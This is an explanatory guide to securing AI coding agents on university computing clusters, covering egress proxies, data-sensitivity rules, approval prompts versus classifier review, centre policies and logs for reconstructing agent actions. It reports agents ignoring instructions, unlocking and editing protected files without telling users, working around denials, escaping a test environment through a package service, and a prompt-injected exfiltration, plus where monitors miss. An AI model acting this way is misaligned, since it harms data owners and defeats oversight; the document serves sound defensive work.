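A hostname check can't distinguish downloads from uploads, so once github.com is on the list, the agent could copy project A's data into a stranger's repository. `git` also needs Ana's access token, which the agent's other commands may be able to read. The proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies, so code in the sandbox can sometimes reach unlisted hosts. NVIDIA's *Best practices* describes a sandbox that ties each destination to particular programs, so that only `git` can reach github.com. This stops a script from uploading files with another program, but the agent can still upload them with `git`.

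The third arrangement uses a proxy that decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again before forwarding it. Programs in the sandbox must trust certificates that the proxy issues. The proxy can then let `git` fetch from project A's repository but refuse an upload or a request for a different repository. It can also keep Ana's token out of the sandbox, where `git` has only a placeholder. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the token on requests to hosts she has chosen. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a similar credential broker, and warns that code in the agent's environment can still read a secret copied there from a secure store.

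Claude Code's built-in proxy has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic and substitutes credentials, but it doesn't filter content. A site that wants to refuse uploads must supply its own proxy, manage the certificates, and secure the proxy, which can read everything passing through it. Simple rules can also fail. Codex's cloud service can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally only retrieve information, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. This rule would block `git fetch`, which normally uses POST to tell the server which versions it needs. It would also still allow GET requests that carry data in their addresses. For a single service, a custom tool may be easier. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes tools that run outside the sandbox and make the authenticated request themselves, so the site doesn't have to decrypt the agent's traffic.

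The domain rules in Claude Code's command sandbox, like its file limits, don't cover MCP servers or the harness's own tools, such as the one that fetches web pages. Some tools connect from outside the cluster. OpenAI's agent service, for example, sends requests to remote MCP servers from OpenAI's computers, so the university's firewall has no effect on them.

Jobs the agent submits are another gap, because they run outside the sandbox and, at Harvard, the compute nodes have outbound access. Giving the agent a second account, such as `ana-agent`, would help because Linux's packet filter can match outgoing traffic by user ID. The centre could then apply the agent's network rules on every node.

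### The connection to the model provider

The agent can't work without its model, so the connection between them has to stay open, even though it carries whatever the agent has read. An approved, encrypted request can still contain protected data, so Li wants agent platforms to enforce rules on this traffic too.

The provider's other customers may also receive data over this connection. Anthropic's Cowork had to allow connections to the company's own servers. Outsiders reported a case to Anthropic in which a malicious file led the agent to upload other files from the user's workspace to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its allowlist. Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", since it permits every function at that address. Its new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. This blocks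 uploads to a stranger's account, but Anthropic still receives whatever the agent reads.

A locally hosted model keeps the text within the university. It needs staff to run it and GPUs that researchers also want for their own jobs, and the centre can't host commercial models whose developers don't release them. The cluster's data limits still apply. Harvard rates its cluster only for the two lowest of its five data levels, so a model there couldn't be used on anything more sensitive. UCR Research Computing's *Research security* lists the University of California, Riverside's cluster storage as approved up to level P3, while P4 data needs special approval and typically a dedicated environment. An agent with a local model can still send data over any other open connection.

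A site gateway is a server between the harness and the provider. Ana changes one address in Claude Code's settings, and the gateway receives her model requests in readable form. It can record them, refuse some, and forward the rest with the university's key. The provider still gets all the text in forwarded requests unless the gateway removes some. The centre also has to block direct connections to the provider, or the agent could bypass the gateway. The main drawback is that the gateway's records would contain unpublished work from many research groups. Aalto Scientific Computing offers a gateway and is testing models hosted in an EU data centre, but still considers it best to use agents only with public or synthetic data.

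Limiting how much data the agent can send does little to protect confidentiality. A paragraph of project B's results is about a kilobyte. Codex resends the conversation with every request, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes, at roughly four characters per token. Any limit loose enough for the agent to work would therefore let the paragraph through, though it could still stop the agent from sending an entire dataset.

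Keeping sensitive data away from the agent works with any provider, and it is the safest choice if the agent can do its task without the data. Synthetic data may not reproduce the problem, though. If one malformed record crashed Ana's job, she might have to build a small artificial file with the same defect. She should also check the code she shares, because settings files in project directories often contain passwords and access keys. Copying only the source files the agent needs is safer than mounting the whole directory read-only.

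### What universities let cloud agents read

Universities classify data by sensitivity and decide which services may process each class. At Harvard, Level 1 is public material, and Level 2 includes most unpublished research data and non-sensitive code, according to the Kempner Institute's *Security and Compliance*. Users of Harvard's cluster may use a cloud agent only on Level 1 data unless their school has an agreement with the provider. If Ana worked there and project A was unpublished, she would have to check her school's agreement before letting the agent read the log.

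FASRC, which runs the cluster, prohibits personal accounts and API keys for work on it, so she couldn't use a personal subscription. FASRC also holds her responsible if her agent breaches a data use agreement, a contract that restricts how researchers may use a dataset.

Chat services can have looser rules. Harvard FAS's *Administrative Staff Policy on Generative AI (GAI) Use* approves ChatGPT Edu for data up to Level 3. That policy is for different users and doesn't explain why its rules are looser, but one possible reason is that a chat user decides what to paste, whereas an agent chooses which files to open.

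Universities can set different rules for the same program. Stanford University IT approves Claude Code for high-risk data, but health information has to go through the university's gateway. SMU's *Using AI Tools with University Data* allows Claude Code only for public data, but allows Codex for both public and private data. The rules can also depend on the type of account. University of Idaho's *Development using AI tools* limits free and Pro Claude accounts to low-risk data and allows moderate-risk data with the university's enterprise account, which includes Claude Code. Northwestern IT's *Data security with AI tools* restricts individual ChatGPT plans to Level 1 data, even if the user opts out of training.

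Ana therefore has to look up her account type as well as the name of the tool. Linux permissions don't record a file's data level, so she also has to apply the rule herself when choosing which directories the agent can read.

### What an allowed service can reach

A convenient allowlist can get very long. The preset list of "common dependencies" for Codex's cloud service has 71 domains, including google.com, azure.com and github.com, which do far more than supply software. Docker warns that agents could use user-generated content on broad domains such as github.com to send data out.

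Internal services can be just as risky. Suppose Ana's university runs a package mirror, a server that downloads software from public registries and keeps copies for the cluster. Her agent can then install a library without internet access of its own. But an agent that took control of the mirror could use the mirror's internet connection. In July 2026, an agent got out of a test environment through a package service it was allowed to use.

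GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends several defences, which would suit a package mirror on a cluster:

- Limit the mirror's outgoing connections to the registries it serves.
- Block clients from its administrative functions, including the one that renews access tokens, because they only need to download files.
- Monitor it for connections that stay open, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any administrative call.
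- Protect it as if it were on the public internet, since untrusted code can reach it.

GitLab expects a mirror's normal traffic to be uniform, with short connections and small downloads. Researchers' traffic varies more, and installing GPU software can require downloading several gigabytes, so a limit on download size would cause false alarms. An administrative call from a compute node would still be a clear warning, because no researcher's job needs to make one.

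A centre is better off configuring a widely used filtering proxy, such as Squid or Envoy, than writing its own. In Anthropic's products, the established isolation software held up, but the company's own allowlist proxy failed. If Ana replaces Claude Code's built-in proxy, Claude Code's domain rules no longer apply to traffic sent through the replacement, so the replacement has to do all the filtering.

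### Servers that the agent starts

An agent can also let connections in, as one did at Harvard. A notebook server displays results in a browser and usually runs code for anyone who has access to it. If it listens on all of the node's network addresses, any machine the firewall allows can connect to it.

A server that listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. On Ana's laptop, those are normally her own, but on a login node they include programs run by everyone else who is logged in. If her notebook server has no password, those users could run code under her account, so it should require a password or token even when it listens only on loopback. Ana can view the notebook from her laptop through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that uses her cluster login.

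In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, each command has a private loopback address. This prevents other users from connecting to a server the command starts, but it also blocks Ana's browser. For a single plot, the agent can save an image instead.

Features for controlling the agent remotely are another way into the server. The Kempner Institute tells users not to turn on remote control, and to log in to the cluster instead if they want to check a session from another device.

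### Ana's network policy

Ana runs the whole harness in a sandbox with no direct network connection. A proxy outside the sandbox inspects the traffic and allows connections to four destinations. The services in this table are hypothetical.

| Destination | What the proxy allows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The university's model gateway | Model requests with this session's token | The agent can't work without a model |
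| The university's package mirror | Downloads | The agent may need the library versions that the failed job used |
| Project A's repository on GitHub | Fetches, using a read-only token that the proxy adds | A recent code change may have caused the crash |
| The cluster's documentation site | Page downloads | The agent may need to look up job limits and error messages |

The proxy blocks everything else without prompting Ana for approval, and it accepts no connections from other machines. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a looser policy for the company's own work, in which unfamiliar domains require approval. Ana prefers automatic blocking because she might approve a plausible-looking address without checking it. She also turns off web search, since a search that runs on the provider's servers wouldn't pass through her proxy.

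Slurm isn't on the list, so Ana saves the failed job's `sacct` record to a file before she starts the agent. If her university has no inspecting proxy, she removes GitHub from the list and fetches the repository herself. If the university has no model gateway, she has to allow the model provider's address instead, and she mounts only files that the university permits her account to send to that provider. When a test needs data from an outside archive, she downloads the data and gives the agent a read-only copy.

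## Human approval and the rules of computing centres

Ana set the proxy to block unfamiliar addresses without asking her. Many computing centres instead want a person to approve what an agent does. Their rules draw on three kinds of control that are often grouped together as "guardrails". An instruction is text meant to make the model behave in a certain way. An approval policy makes the harness stop and wait for an answer, and a sandbox makes forbidden actions fail.

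### "Never delete raw data"

If project A has this rule for its instrument data, Ana can write it into AGENTS.md, a text file in the project directory that most harnesses load before the agent starts work. Purdue's computing centre, RCAC, sets similar rules for whole clusters in files that it places on its machines. RCAC's *Context Files (/etc/agents.d)* reproduces these files, which include an instruction not to run bulk deletions without confirming with the user.

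The model may never receive this text. According to RCAC's *Shared Context*, an agent using Purdue's tool server gets it only if the agent reads that resource or the user attaches it. A model that has the text may still not follow it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 38 of them the model ignored an explicit instruction, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction from the conversation when it condensed a long session.

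An "ask before deleting" rule in AGENTS.md is still only an instruction. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a user who typed "Continué" to keep a conversation going. The agent took the word as approval to install software and began at once. Under an approval policy, the harness holds a particular command until the user answers a prompt about it, so a stray word in the conversation can't approve it.

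But the harness has to recognise a deletion before it can request approval for it. Most harnesses compare the text of a command with a list of patterns, and a pattern for `rm` doesn't match a Python script that removes the same files. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which such filters had failed. The rule should also cover overwriting, since an agent can empty a file without deleting it. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the study, 44% involved writing and 39% involved deletion.

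If Ana mounts the raw data read-only in a sandbox, the kernel refuses both, whatever command the agent uses. But Anthropic warns that an agent can still change a project directory that the sandbox leaves writable, so raw data stored there has no protection. Containers on Purdue's clusters don't protect the data either, because RCAC mounts home, project and scratch storage in them with write access. Marking the files read-only isn't enough, because an agent running as Ana can undo that. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) records a session in which an agent removed a file's read-only setting, edited the file despite a written rule protecting it, and never told the user.

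| Control | What happens when the agent tries to delete the data | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nothing stops the attempt, though the model may decide against making it | The model ignores the text or no longer has it |
| Approval policy | The harness asks Ana | The pattern doesn't match the command, or Ana approves it |
| Sandbox with the data mounted read-only | The kernel returns an error | The deletion happens outside the sandbox, for example in a submitted job |

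Instructions are still worth writing because they can express rules that a mount can't, such as "look in project B only if the job script points there", and they spare the agent many failed attempts. But they shouldn't be the only protection for irreplaceable data.

### What five centres require

Clapham, of the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain, told a mailing list on clusters that the community seemed split (*HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, 2026). Some centres were "advancing with hope as a strategy", some kept agents completely segregated, and others refused them.

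Several American centres have published rules. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* prohibits agents from working unattended. NERSC recommends freedom within limits. RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* allows agents and holds their users responsible for them, an approach that Lentner describes as engagement instead of prohibition. CHTC, the high-throughput computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and NCAR focus on what agents do on login nodes. The last column of the table is an assessment of what ordinary cluster tools could enforce.

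| Centre | Main rules | Reasons | What the centre could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The user approves every action; no independent job submission, unattended control or autonomous subagents | Agents act unpredictably, and their behaviour is hard to reconstruct after an incident | A ban on job submission, if agents have their own accounts; otherwise it can stop agents it notices |
| NERSC | The agent works freely in one directory and asks before going further; full access only in an isolated environment | Too many prompts become meaningless, and an unrestricted agent does damage faster than a person can react | The limits of a sandbox, if the centre supplies one and users start it |
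| Purdue | Real work goes through Slurm with a time limit; the user confirms destructive actions | An agent can issue commands faster than its user can read them | Time limits on jobs, but not the confirmation |
| CHTC | Agents prepare and troubleshoot jobs but don't run the computation on login nodes or work unattended for long | Agents leave temporary files, repeatedly query shared services and start long-running processes | Processor, memory and process limits for everyone on the node |
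| NCAR | No auto-accept mode on shared systems; heavy commands go to batch nodes; no searches from the top of the file tree | A person can catch a runaway submission loop or a recursive deletion, and wide searches slow storage for everyone | Limits on heavy use, but not the choice of mode |

Arizona and NERSC disagree most clearly about subagents. Arizona prohibits agents from starting or running them autonomously, while NERSC recommends giving them narrow tasks, partly because this makes the work easier to audit.

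The rules that require approval are the hardest to enforce. Even if staff can tell that a job came from an agent, they can't tell whether anyone read the command first, because the approval happens inside a program that Ana installed and configured herself.

Purdue's computing centre, RCAC, used to publish settings for five harnesses and describe them as enforced on its clusters. It withdrew them after testing. *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that a system-wide file "does not reliably control" a harness that each user installs. *Using AI Agents* now recommends that users run the harness on their own computers and connect to the cluster through the centre's tool servers, which puts the approval settings even further from the centre's control.

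Centres have more success with rules about effects. A limit on memory or the number of queued jobs works the same way whether a person or an agent gives the command. A rule that treats agents differently needs something like the separate account `ana-agent`. The centre could set that account's job limit to zero, so Ana would have to submit every job herself. She could still break the rule by starting the agent under her own account, so the centre would also need monitoring and penalties. Arizona reserves the right to terminate agents and their jobs, which can limit the damage once staff notice them.

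Ana could also break NCAR's rule without meaning to, because new Claude Code sessions on several plans now start in auto mode.

### How long it would take to check every command

At 3.53 commands a minute, the median for agents on Harvard's cluster, an eight-hour session contains

3.53 × 60 × 8 ≈ 1,700 commands.

If Ana spent ten seconds on each approval request, she would need about 17,000 seconds, or 4.7 hours. The agent would wait for every answer, so eight hours of work would take nearly thirteen hours.

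Few people would want a prompt for each of these commands. Many of the commands only list a directory or print part of a file, and a single approved line may start several processes that the Harvard researchers counted separately. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. If the same reduction applied to all 1,700 commands, about 270 prompts would remain, and Ana could answer them in 45 minutes.

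Ten seconds is more than enough for her to check `ls`, but too little for the prompts that matter, such as a job script that calls two other scripts.

### What people do with the prompts

Most evidence on how often users approve agents' actions comes from Anthropic, which sells an alternative to manual approval. It first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then put the figure at 97% in August 2026. Most commands probably deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. A plan is written for a person to read, and it arrives while the user is still thinking about the task.

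According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover everything run with Python or Node, which is close to allowing any command.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through a coding session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. If every command produced a prompt, Ana would reach her fiftieth in fourteen minutes.

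The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, so Ana might pay more attention to project A. A separate experiment found more careful users. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. When a model reviewed the actions first, it passed all seven on to the participants, who blocked them 53.9% of the time.

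People who had written their own rules in advance did worse, blocking about 40%. They had mostly chosen "ask" instead of "allow" or "never", and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Ana could make the same mistake with raw data. If she already knows that the agent should never delete it, "never" is a better rule than "ask".

Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. A researcher sees far more prompts, written as shell commands, and few of them are dangerous. These differences may explain much of the gap between Yan's results and Anthropic's, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

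In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit rather than growing trust. Even an attentive user may lack the information she needs to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. For example, a prompt to copy a file into a shared directory looks harmless unless Ana remembers that the agent wrote project B's results into that file an hour earlier.

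Users can approve fewer of an agent's actions without supervising it less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its users, experienced users let the agent proceed on its own more often but also interrupted it more.

### Letting a model approve

The usual remedies for approval fatigue have drawbacks. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), "always allow" quietly widens what the user trusts, and skipping prompts inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that in commercial agents, the only alternative to constant prompts is often a model that reviews actions, and users may have little control over it.

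Claude Code's auto mode uses such a reviewer, a classifier with two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders only what the filter has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Over 1,700 commands, the filter alone would raise about 144 false alarms, and the two stages together about seven.

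The second stage also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. By Anthropic's own figures, the full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. A request to "clean up", for example, does not authorise every deletion that might fit that description.

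Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the possible damage or the risk was not. They then examined the 253 actions that changed something and found a miss rate of 81.0%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a false alarm rate of 19.8% and says the tasks included cancelling jobs and removing old files. Cancelling jobs and removing old files would both be ordinary requests on a cluster.

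The 17% and the 81% measure different things. Anthropic selected its 52 cases from its own employees' sessions, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately made every request ambiguous. They also tested an older version than the one Anthropic made the default in August. Neither figure predicts how often auto mode would fail Ana, but together they give her good reason to name the job and the directories she means.

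In the test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, whereas they rejected only six that it had allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

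On this evidence, the classifier is probably better than a tired person at spotting an obviously dangerous command. It is much less reliable when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and says that auto mode may be worse than manual approval for anyone who reads every action.

Ana could give the classifier her rule about raw data, since auto mode accepts custom rules that it treats as absolute. The classifier is a model and could still fail to recognise that a command breaks the rule, so she should also keep the read-only mount.

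### When a prompt is worth the interruption

Asking Ana makes the most sense for actions that are rare, irreversible and clear to her at a glance. Examples are the prompt "Delete 1.2 TB of project A's raw data, which has no backup" and a request to submit a job that would use half of her remaining allocation. She knows things about the data and the budget that neither the agent nor a classifier can look up, and she would have time to think if the harness prompted her twice a day.

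Current approval prompts usually show only the command, so a prompt for `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do. Zhong and colleagues counted 31 reports in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the harm, and 80 in which the user had turned prompts off. People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so we can't tell from these numbers how often approval works.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could state whether an action can be undone. On a cluster, this often depends on where the file is. Purdue, for example, takes automatic snapshots of home directories, but doesn't back up scratch space and purges it after 60 days of inactivity. A harness could include these policies in a prompt if the centre published them in a machine-readable form.

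Refusing a command may not prevent the action, because agents often look for another way after a denial. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent not to work around the block, but the agent may not follow that instruction. If the action must not happen, the sandbox has to block it too.

Ana could also review changes instead of commands. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sets aside everything an agent writes or deletes until the user accepts it. The agent works as if its changes had taken effect, and at the end the user gets a list of files added, changed, renamed or deleted. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes waited for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

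With such a system, Ana would find `tmp_run` on the list of deletions while the checkpoints still existed. But nobody can take back a secret the agent has read, so YoloFS prompts for approval before it allows access to sensitive files. YoloFS is a kernel file system designed for agents on a user's own machine, so a centre would have to install it and test it with parallel storage before Ana could use it.

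### Answering for commands nobody read

Four of the five centres state explicitly that users answer for their agents. Purdue holds users accountable for what an agent does "exactly as if you had typed it yourself", and CHTC says that "The agent did it" is no excuse. Someone has to restore the files and explain the lost computing time, and it makes practical sense for that to be Ana, because she chose to start the agent and the other users of the cluster had no say.

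However, the comparison with typing is too crude for judging Ana's conduct. If she types `rm -r tmp_run`, she means to delete the directory. If she approves a script that happens to delete it, she may only have wanted the diagnosis to continue. If a classifier approved the script, she made no decision about it. She may have to repair the damage in all three cases, but it would be odd to blame her equally for each.

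It is fairer to hold her responsible for decisions she could make carefully. Before the session, she decides what the agent can reach, whether irreplaceable data has a backup and when the agent must stop. Afterwards, she decides whether to copy its repair back into project A. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends building reviews around this kind of decision, where proposed work takes effect outside the agent's workspace. A named person is responsible for the decision and works from a list of what they must establish before accepting the work.

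For the failed job, Ana would have to confirm that the repair changes only the files it should, that the test job now finishes, and that the raw data is unchanged. She could compare the files with the originals, read the job's exit code and check the data against stored checksums. This might take twenty minutes, and she could then honestly say she had done it. The same source suggests measuring how often reviewers approve work without opening the evidence, so that a research group could tell whether its reviews had also become a habit.

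The centre has responsibilities too, because Ana can't create a second account, keep snapshots of shared storage or make project data read-only on every compute node. If the centre provides none of these and tells her to approve every command, it gives her a duty that would take more than half a working day and most people would perform badly. Her approval would then do more to assign blame than to prevent damage. To judge her fairly after a deletion, the centre would also need to know whether she, one of her standing rules or a classifier had allowed the command, which Slurm doesn't record.

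## What each log records about an agent's actions

Slurm doesn't record who or what approved a command, but other logs on Ana's cluster may contain some of that information. The harness keeps a transcript, the kernel can record every program that starts, and the storage servers can record every directory deletion. None of these logs covers both the reason for an action and its effects, so an investigator has to combine several.

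### Logs, transcripts, traces, audit records and provenance

An event log lists events in chronological order, and each entry makes sense on its own. A transcript, like the one the harness keeps, has to be read in sequence. A trace consists of linked entries called spans. Each span represents an operation with a start and an end, and usually includes the ID of the span that started it.

An audit record helps hold someone accountable, so it lists who acted, what they did, what they acted on and the result. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), a set of design patterns for agent software, adds the request that triggered the action, the session and the agent's reasoning. How far recorded reasoning can be trusted is a separate problem. Yu's software writes one entry before each action and another afterwards, so an action that never finishes still leaves a record.

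Provenance is the recorded chain from a file or result back to the actions and inputs that produced it. If Ana publishes a plot, its provenance includes the job, code version and data used to make it. A cluster's event log can contain every command and still lack provenance. In their study of Harvard's cluster, Zheng and colleagues point out that agents work directly through the shell and the scheduler, where nothing naturally captures it. A later reviewer may be unable to tell which run produced a published result and which were abandoned variants.

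### One deletion in eight logs

Suppose the agent caused the 13:07 deletion of `tmp_run` by running `free_space.sh`, an old helper script in project A that removes every directory whose name begins with `tmp_`. The log lines below are invented and shortened.

The harness transcript has two entries for it:

```
13:07:11 session=s7f3 call=41 shell "bash free_space.sh"
13:07:19 session=s7f3 call=41 exit=0 "1.4 TB freed"
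```

Earlier entries contain Ana's request and everything the model had read. But the transcript may not link the name `tmp_run` to the deletion unless the agent opened the script before running it. The transcript may also not be on the server. Liu and colleagues recommend running the agent on the researcher's own computer when a cluster has shared login nodes, and the harness then normally keeps its transcript on that computer.

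Shell history is even less help:

```
claude
```

Bash, the usual Linux shell, saves the lines a person types into an interactive session. A harness normally starts its commands in non-interactive shells, which keep no history. Ana's history therefore shows that she launched the agent, but not what it did.

Process accounting is an old Unix facility in which the kernel writes a short record whenever a process ends:

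```
rm uid=5012 pid=30415 ppid=30412 start=13:07:12 elapsed=6.8s exit=0
```

Here `pid` is the process ID and `ppid` is its parent's ID. The record includes the program's name but not its arguments, so it shows that `rm` ran for almost seven seconds but not what it removed. A process has no record until it exits, so an agent process that runs for days is missing from the log during that time.

Linux audit gives much more detail. An administrator writes rules about particular files, system calls or programs, and the kernel creates an event when a system call matches one. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* has an example in which a user tries to read a protected configuration file and fails. The event consists of four records with the same time and serial number, covering the system call, the working directory, the file and the command line. Three of the records for Ana's directory might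 look like this:

```
SYSCALL unlinkat success=yes ppid=30412 pid=30415 auid=5012
        uid=5012 ses=118 exe="/usr/bin/rm" key="projA"
CWD     cwd="/projects/A"
PATH    name="tmp_run" nametype=DELETE
```

`unlinkat` is the system call that removes a file or directory, and `ses` is the login session number. The `auid` field holds the user ID set at login. According to Red Hat's *Audit System Reference*, every process inherits this ID, even when the user's identity changes. If the agent has its own account, `ana-agent`, and Ana starts it after logging in as herself, the audit log records the agent's ID in `uid` and Ana's in `auid`. The log therefore shows which account acted and who is responsible.

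eBPF lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel without changing the kernel itself. The kernel first verifies that the program will finish and will stay within its permitted memory. The administrator then attaches it to a chosen point. A tracepoint is a marker that the kernel's developers placed somewhere useful, such as where a new program starts. A kprobe attaches to almost any function in the kernel, and a uprobe attaches to a function in an ordinary program or library. Whenever a process reaches that point, the kernel runs the attached program, which copies a few details into a buffer, and the process continues. A monitoring program outside the kernel reads the buffer.

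```
13:07:12 exec pid=30415 ppid=30412 args="rm -r tmp_run"
```

The probe that produced this line records programs as they start. If a Python script removed the same directory through its own system calls, the log would show the removal only if the administrator had also attached a probe to `unlinkat`. Zheng and colleagues note that eBPF could have collected their Harvard data more efficiently than sampling did, but would have required instrumenting the kernel of a working facility.

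Scheduler accounting has no entry for 13:07, because the deletion took place on a login node. It has only last night's failure:

```
job=48213 user=ana state=FAILED exit=1:0 end=03:42
```

If the agent had submitted the script as a job, Slurm would have logged a second line like this one. That line still wouldn't list the files the job removed.

Storage servers can keep their own audit trail. Lustre, a file system common on large clusters, can write a changelog of files created, renamed and removed:

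```
13:07:18 RMDIR uid=5012 client=login2 job=rm.5012 name=tmp_run
```

The changelog records the deletion no matter which node it came from. Sites usually leave reads out of the changelog because there are so many, so it wouldn't show that the agent had read project B's results.

Network flow records summarize connections:

```
13:07:10-13:07:21 login2 -> model-gateway:443 out=410KB in=3KB
```

The deletion itself may not produce a line, depending on where the site collects these records. This line shows that some program on the login node exchanged data with the model at about that time. It doesn't identify the user, and encryption hides the content.

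| Log | What it leaves out | Who controls it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness transcript | What a script did after it started | The user | A little disk space |
| Shell history | Nearly everything an agent runs | The user | Almost none |
| Process accounting | Arguments, files, processes still running | Administrators | 64 bytes per process on current Linux |
| Linux audit | The user's request, and anything no rule covers | Administrators | Small or large, depending on the rules |
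| eBPF probes | Any call that has no probe | Administrators | Software in every node's kernel, and some running time |
| Scheduler accounting | Login nodes, and what a job did to files | Administrators | Little, since the scheduler needs most of the data anyway |
| Storage audit | Reads, in most set-ups, and the purpose of a change | Storage staff | Space and work on the metadata servers |
| Network flow records | User, process and content | Network staff | Little per connection |

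Estimates of Linux audit's overhead vary widely. *APTSHIELD* (2021), a paper on an intrusion detection system, measured a drop of about 0.3% in a standard benchmark with auditing on. *Ellipsis* (2022), a study of auditing on real-time systems, refers to large computation and storage overheads. Both can be right, because the overhead depends on how many system calls match an audit rule. Ana's centre would have to measure it with its own rules and jobs.

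### Joining the records by hand

The transcript contains the task but not what the script did. The system logs contain the deletion but not the task. An investigator who starts from the missing directory can work backwards in four steps:

1. The storage record gives a user, a node, a time and the program `rm`.
2. The audit log has a matching deletion by process 30415, whose parent was 30412.
3. The eBPF record for 30412 shows that it was `bash free_space.sh` and that its parent, 21877, was the harness.
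4. The transcript has the same command one second before `rm` started, as call 41 of session s7f3.

Process numbers link most of the steps in this chain, but the last step depends on a similar time and identical text, because the transcript in this example doesn't record the number of the process that the harness started. If Ana had two agents in project A and both ran the script at 13:07, she couldn't tell from these lines which call removed the directory. A harness could prevent this by writing the process number next to each tool call.

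| Field | Where it appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Every log except a plain shell history | Clocks on different nodes drift apart, and busy nodes do many things at once |
| User | Most system logs | It is the same for Ana and an agent that runs as Ana |
| Process and parent process | Process accounting, audit, eBPF | Linux reuses the numbers, and a container can number its processes separately |
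| Login session | Audit | It includes whatever Ana does in the same login |
| Job number | Slurm, some storage logs, often the transcript | Work on login nodes has none |
| Harness session and tool call | Transcript | System logs don't normally contain them |
| Agent | Transcript, or the user ID if the agent has its own account | Several agents can share one account or one process |

A process number identifies a process only when combined with the name of the node and the time the process started. If the harness runs inside a sandbox with its own process list, the number it records may differ from the one in the kernel's log.

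### Joining them automatically

Three research systems try to join the two sides automatically. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, whose lead author is not the Zheng of the Harvard study, collect both sides with eBPF:

1. Uprobes on the encryption library's functions for sending and receiving copy the model's text before encryption or after decryption.
2. A tracepoint and several kprobes record new programs, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes that don't descend from the agent.
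3. A program outside the kernel links each model response to later events. It considers whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether a file name, address or command from the response appears in the event.
4. A second language model reads the joined record and assesses whether the actions fit the task.

In one trial, planted text in a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight collected 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the record a high attack score. In another trial, AgentSight detected an agent that kept repeating a failed search. A third trial with six cooperating agents produced 3,153 merged events and showed that the agents were delaying each other by locking files. Each trial was a single demonstration, and the paper gives no false alarm rate.

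The developers also timed Claude Code on three tasks, three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the running time when the agent explored a repository, 4.9% (1.1 seconds) when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a program. A remote model's response time can easily vary by 1.1 seconds, so three runs don't establish the overhead very precisely.

AgentSight's time window is a problem when people must approve commands before they run. If Ana takes ten seconds to answer an approval prompt, the command starts long after the window has closed, and AgentSight can use only the other two signals.

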